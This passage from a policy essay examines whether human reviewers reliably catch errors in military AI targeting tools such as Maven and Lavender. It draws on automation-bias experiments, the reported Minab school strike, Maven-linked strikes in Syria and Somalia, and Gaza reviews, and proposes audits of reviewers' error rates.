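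Half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so following the advice was not clearly unreasonable. The experiment is better evidence of which people follow a machine's advice than of how well trained analysts check it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

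This result is encouraging about future officers, but it isn't clear that training explains it. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group and took the test three years later. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent, although the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

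Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because they apparently counted cadets who were already right, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting correct advice. Their totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Aversion can still be deadly, as in their example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification.

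The cadets' results also show that much error does not come from automation bias. Suppose they were wrong as often in the test as during practice, 23 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, their own first answer would match it in 23 percent of cases, and they would switch to it in another 8 percent. If targeting staff did the same with the 45 wrong candidates in the invented example, they would approve about 14, most of which they would have gotten wrong without the advice.

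### Simulated decisions to strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested conditions closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

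Comparing two sources of advice doesn't show whether people catch errors. Reviewers could trust an AI less than an officer and still approve too many bad targets from both. The researchers write in their abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, that explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. Explanations may have done so, but a smaller gap in approvals isn't evidence of better checking unless people also rejected the wrong targets.

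The results also seem to conflict with the Israeli officer's account of approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty reviews were probably incorrect. Another possibility is that soldiers take more care when researchers are watching.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a much more worrying result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72 percent before the advice, but 54 percent after the robot disagreed.

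In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found almost the reverse. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the robot's.

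The cadets could see for themselves whether someone was holding a rifle or a camera, while the robot's partners had only a faint memory to go on. That difference is a likelier reason the cadets ignored the labels than the researchers' warning about errors, which Dobos and colleagues suggest was part of the reason. The robot also told people that it could be wrong, and they followed it anyway. Holbrook and colleagues say their task wasn't meant to model real military procedures, but it may be a fair comparison for a reviewer who sees a label and a confidence score without access to the image behind them.

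### Time pressure

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people online whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again. The system was right on 72 of 78 pairs, or 92.3 percent, and the researchers told participants this.

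The system's help improved people's accuracy at every speed, most of all under the greatest time pressure. But when the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at every speed. On average, people using the system did worse than the system alone, because they overruled it in the wrong cases. These participants had to give their final answers after the photographs had gone, whereas an analyst could still look at the image while deciding. The effect may also depend on the task being hard, since an earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern but the result was not statistically significant.

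A higher score for the software isn't enough reason for the military to remove human reviewers. The face-matching score counts every mistake equally, but bombing the wrong building is usually far worse than missing a launcher.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because the first reviewer's verdict can sway the second. In the invented example, a second person who also caught four in five errors would cut the 9 wrong targets to about 2, provided the two worked independently. But Hua and colleagues cite research in which an earlier verdict swayed people whether it came from a computer or another person. A lawyer reviewing a file that an analyst has already approved is in much the same position.

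*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports an experiment with 28 participants. An index of their reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. They abandoned correct answers for wrong advice at the same rate with or without it, about 7 percent. When they did follow wrong advice, they moved further towards it when rushed, so haste seems to have made their mistakes larger but not more frequent.

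More time doesn't guarantee better checking either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people worse at judging when to use AI advice and slightly lowered their accuracy. Putting participants' pay at risk also hurt their performance, even though they spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice. High stakes may make reviewers slower and more anxious without making them more accurate.

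### How far the results apply to targeting staff

The experiments show that people, including soldiers, can make both kinds of mistake, and they suggest what makes each more likely. We can't work out an error rate for MSS from them. If reviewers gave way on the 45 wrong candidates in the invented example as often as Holbrook's participants gave way to the robot, 26 would get through, while the cadets' results suggest 14. Nobody knows which figure, if either, is close to what a trained cell would let through.

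In the aircraft, robot and face-matching experiments, people committed to an answer before they got any advice, whereas in MSS a yellow box marks the object before the analyst has judged it. Answering first probably makes people more willing to defend their own view, so these experiments may understate automation bias in a real cell. However, Dobos and colleagues put the labels on screen from the start and found no effect, which is evidence against this. A direct test would randomly assign some reviewers to judge before seeing the box.

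How often the advice is wrong also matters. In the aircraft experiments, half the advice was wrong and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, whereas targeting staff may use much more accurate software for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

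Better software could therefore lead to less careful review. If a model wrongly flagged 45 objects and its users caught four in five of those errors, 9 wrong targets would get through. If an improved model wrongly flagged only 15, but its users trusted it so much that they caught only two in five, 9 would still get through.

Trained staff might resist this better than volunteers. But they also work under orders, and no survey of individuals tests how those orders affect their judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even when no operator is biased.

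### The claims about Maven

CSIS claims that MSS speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." It bases this on users' ability to validate AI labels inside the software, which makes checking convenient but doesn't show how carefully people check. To support the claim, CSIS would need error rates for similar targets with and without MSS.

By contrast, GZERO Media reported that the journalist Katrina Manson described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as candidates appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. According to the same report, Manson said the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding".

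This is one man's experience, and it isn't clear how many of the candidates he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were valid, he was right to accept nearly all of them. It is more troubling that he couldn't see why they were recommended, because without the reasons he would struggle to spot the invalid ones.

His change of mind fits what Lyell and Coiera found. Manson told Hendrix that when Project Maven first sent its algorithms to Somalia, the boxes flickered and the models picked up everything, so analysts quickly stopped using them. As Maven went from bad to good, people went from ignoring it to readily accepting its suggestions. That is mostly sensible, but it leaves them badly prepared for when good software fails.

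Fewer people may also be in a position to notice errors. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson learned that the system's developers counted six points in the decision cycle that involved people. Computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

Nilza Amaral, of the London think tank Chatham House, warned during the war that people "may rely too much on the system" and fail to double-check it. Approval could become "a mere formality", she said in remarks that Klare quotes. The experiments make this fear reasonable, but they don't show that it is inevitable, since both the Israeli personnel and the Australian cadets resisted the machine's influence.

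Defenders of the software can reply that people also made many mistakes without it. The average person gets 20 to 30 percent of unfamiliar face matches wrong even in good conditions, according to Hua and colleagues, and people get worse as they tire. Analysts who had to piece together a target from scattered systems and printouts surely missed things too, and much of the material never got a human check. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, which means Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

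Slow approval isn't necessarily careful either. In 2015, planners in the campaign against Islamic State said that approving a target could take over 45 days, according to David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A building's use could change in that time. The magazine also describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources to show whether civilians are in or near a proposed target. If the software works, it could show a reviewer something that an exhausted analyst would have missed.

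This reply is a persuasive case for using software to search imagery and gather evidence, but a much weaker one for approving targets faster, because a commander could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly. Supporting it would also require the same evidence as CSIS's claim, a comparison of error rates before and after.

### Tests that used Maven

The Air Force has run experiments with MSS, but its public accounts don't include the rate at which reviewers caught errors. Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* describes one at a battle lab in Nevada, meant to test whether MSS and another AI tool could improve the speed, scale and accuracy of dynamic targeting. The account gives no results for accuracy, but the captain who led the experiment said that he expected the data to show eventually that automation helped, and that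 the next step was for the AI to work more accurately.

In June 2025 the same lab compared recommendations from an application built under MSS with courses of action that operators had worked out without it. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) quotes the lead planner, who said her team focused more on the accuracy of recommendations than on their quantity. Observers recorded where people and software differed, but the article doesn't report how often they differed or which was right. This experiment also compared people with the software instead of having them check its output, as a test of review would.

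Another Air Force test of AI in battle management, called DASH 2, produced figures for speed and volume. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, so whoever chooses among them has many more to consider.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that militaries should test the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when people must get through thousands of outputs. The Nevada lab is well placed to do this because it generates its own simulated data. It could plant wrong candidates among the right ones, vary how fast candidates arrive, and count how many of the wrong ones the staff approve.

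## What investigations of actual strikes show

Investigations can show how one mistake got past reviewers, but not how often reviewers make mistakes. In the worst known case from the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab, US forces apparently relied on a target record about ten years out of date. Maven's role in the strike is still unclear.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Many reports call the school a girls' school, but boys were also killed.

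Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Both reports use the number 168, so someone probably confused the total with the number of children. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Iranian official counts range from 155 to more than 175. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, gives a September figure of more than 150 dead, including 123 children.

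The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and had once been inside the base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2016 the school also had its own entrance, according to The New Arab. Prospect reports that Google Earth showed a clinic and an outdoor play area nearby as early as 2017.

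Public information was enough to find the school. It had a website and was active on social media, and The Business Standard's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* describes archived copies of the site that place the school beside the Guards' compound.

### What US officials have said about the cause

Almost everything known about the cause comes from leaks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported that CENTCOM had used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for the target coordinates. President Trump had first blamed Iran, but later said he wasn't sure who was responsible, and then that he would accept the investigation's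 results.

Later leaks help explain why the old record remained. According to a Los Angeles Times story reported by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note, but others missed it and the relevant computer systems didn't exchange data. CNN's sources, as relayed by The New Arab, said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but the findings never reached the target database. The two accounts could describe the same failure.

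CNN's three sources also said that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. One source said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to Vedomosti, the review attributed the strike to old intelligence, late satellite image updates and excessive trust in AI.

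The Pentagon does not appear to have released a final account of the strike. It opened a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week (ARY News' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026)). Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed another Bloomberg story.

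The explanation therefore relies mostly on anonymous officials. Still, several large news organisations have reported the use of outdated data over more than six months, and the satellite images are consistent with it. These organisations may share some sources, but it would be surprising if they were all wrong about the outdated data. There is less support for the reported warnings and the decision to ignore them.

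### What is unknown about Maven's part

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. The leaks don't settle this. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, says the Pentagon used Maven, along with outdated data and satellite images.

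Semafor's account and the review's reported criticism of excessive trust in AI can both be true, since trusting software too much is a human mistake. The kind of error depends on what people trusted. If MSS only displayed the DIA's record, an analyst who believed the screen was relying on the DIA's data. If MSS also ranked the site as important, it may have moved an old entry to the top of the list without anyone rechecking the building. If a vision model labelled the school as a military building, that would be a recognition error. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened, if any did.

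*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Old records were a danger in much earlier wars too. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases staff used to check targets didn't have the embassy's correct location. People reviewed that target without Maven, and they couldn't have found the mistake in those databases.

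### Which check should have caught the error

The law required staff to establish that the building was a military objective at the time of the attack, and that check was the most obvious chance to catch the error. A recent image would have shown the wall and the separate entrance, and a web search would have found a school there.

The no-strike list should have provided a second chance to catch the error, since schools belong on it. Either nobody had added this school or nobody matched its entry to the target, and the leaks don't make clear which. The estimate of civilian harm should have provided a third chance. But if the record described the building as part of the base, planners would have treated it as part of the target and had no reason to count children inside.

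One wrong entry could therefore have caused several checks to fail, even if everyone did their job properly. Semafor similarly says that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photos with older ones. Adding another lawyer or a more senior officer would probably not have helped if they had read the same file. Somebody had to look at evidence from outside the original record, and Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of images.

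Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right, the platform was already showing staff warnings about old intelligence, and another tool had recorded the change. For this site, that appears to weaken any Pentagon argument that it wasn't feasible to recheck every site before the war.

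### Speed, staffing and stale records

An outdated record best explains the error. Staff hadn't corrected it even though the wall was visible by 2016, almost ten years before the strike. The first day's rate of about 42 targets an hour can't explain why the record stayed wrong for so long. Staff may have paid it too little attention, since The New York Times reported that Iran's navy was a low priority for the DIA.

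Haste is a bigger concern in the last few weeks before the attack. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays a Washington Post story, staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in that period. Each target came with extensive intelligence, some of it several years old. It isn't clear whether the school was among the additions or had been on a list for years. Either way, a growing list leaves less time to recheck each entry unless more people do the checking.

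Even at an hour per target, 20 people working 12-hour days could have rechecked everything US forces struck on the first day in a little over four days. Rechecking the whole list, which may have held about 16,000 targets, would have taken them 67 days. It would have been sensible to start with the first day's targets, which presumably included the school.

A lack of reviewers therefore seems a poor excuse if recent images were available and planners knew the first day's targets about a week ahead. The reported decision to ignore the warnings looks more like a choice about priorities. Lawfare argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI. This fits the evidence on the outdated record, but it is too early to clear the software, because the Pentagon hasn't explained what people trusted it to do.

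The Minab case supports the worry that software can make an old target list much quicker to use without making it any more accurate. It isn't evidence that someone approved the school in a few seconds, since reviewers may have spent an hour on the file and still got it wrong. Software could also have helped, for example by automatically comparing images and flagging every site that had changed since its last review.

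### Earlier strikes that investigators linked to Maven

The leaks about Minab explain the bad record but not what Maven did. In a 2019 strike in Syria, Maven's role is known, but any error behind the strike is unexplained. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha when Project Maven's vision models detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home.

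*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, bases its account of this case on Katrina Manson's book and Barakat's interview with the US public radio network NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people in it were enemies. A test of how accurately the model detects vehicles would count this case as a success.

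Another joint inquiry, by Airwars and the British news site The Independent, linked Maven's computer vision to a US air strike that killed a student. In late 2024 the military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. But when the reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

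That answer is worrying if it is accurate, because the military can't work out whether AI-assisted strikes go wrong more often than others if it doesn't know which strikes used AI. The records may exist, though, and the spokesperson may not have had access to them.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years on either side of December 2017, when Project Maven's models arrived at an airbase there. Airwars published the study in November 2026 with The Intercept, an American news site. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's article. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

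| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 came from the increase in deaths per strike.

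The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). This rise is also uncertain, because a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Looser rules would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without Maven.

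Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. By Manson's account, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the models, so the models can't have caused many deaths. The accuracy figures are also for the 2017 vision models, which came before the targeting software that US forces used in Iran.

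The design therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase, and the study doesn't claim it can. According to The Intercept's article, establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A better design would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement, but only the military could supply the data.

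The study is more useful for challenging advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence for this claim. The Somalia figures provide none. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Intercept's article included no reply from the Pentagon.

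### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of how long a reviewer spent on a target comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 and Local Call of Lavender, the system that proposed people as targets. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described the 20-second checks of a target's sex. The officers also said that a sample check had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time.

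If both statements are true, roughly one person in ten on the list was there by mistake, and the review can have caught very few of these errors, because checking that the target was male would remove only the women.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* adds that the army presents its AI systems as a way to make attacks more precise. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what analysts were supposed to do and the officer described what he did. Outsiders can't check the officer's account, and his habits may not have been typical.

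The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so the number of targets doesn't explain his speed. He apparently believed that his review added nothing, and more time would probably not have changed that.

Lavender is a poor guide to the time people spend reviewing targets in MSS. It rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, which a reviewer can't confirm by looking at a photograph. MSS mostly shows objects and places, which an analyst can often recognise. But human review could fail in the same way with both systems if reviewers confirm whatever is easiest to check, which was the target's sex in Gaza and may have been whether the coordinates matched the file in Minab.

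### Why these cases don't give an error rate

Klare writes that the White House called all the targets legitimate, while The New York Times and other outlets also reported the destruction of civilian facilities in Iran, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. But a damaged civilian building doesn't by itself show that a reviewer made a mistake, because the weapon may have missed, or planners may have expected the damage and judged it acceptable.

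The same problem affects official counts of civilian deaths. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that US forces killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, one of them on a port (Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026)). Both strikes might have hit exactly the places planners chose. The report does show that the Pentagon can publish findings on individual strikes when Congress requires it to.

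Dividing the known mistakes by the number of targets gives only a minimum error rate. One wrong target among the first day's 1,000 or so would be a rate of 0.1 percent. The Minab strike drew investigators because it killed so many children beside a base that anyone could find on a satellite image. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a weapons store would probably never make the news. If reviewers had been wrong about 1 percent of the campaign's 13,000 targets, there would be 130 mistakes, and the public might hear of only a few.

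Investigations of strikes also miss the errors that reviewers caught, such as any schools and clinics, even 500 of them, that staff dismissed as targets before the war. Measuring how well reviewers caught errors would require counting both the wrong candidates they dismissed and the wrong ones they approved. The share of recommendations they rejected would not be enough, since a high share could mean careful reviewers or bad software.

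The Pentagon could get a much better estimate by choosing struck targets at random and investigating each one as thoroughly as the Minab strike, whether or not anyone had complained. If it examined 300 and found no mistakes, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. Even then, there could have been as many as 130 wrong targets in the first 38 days.
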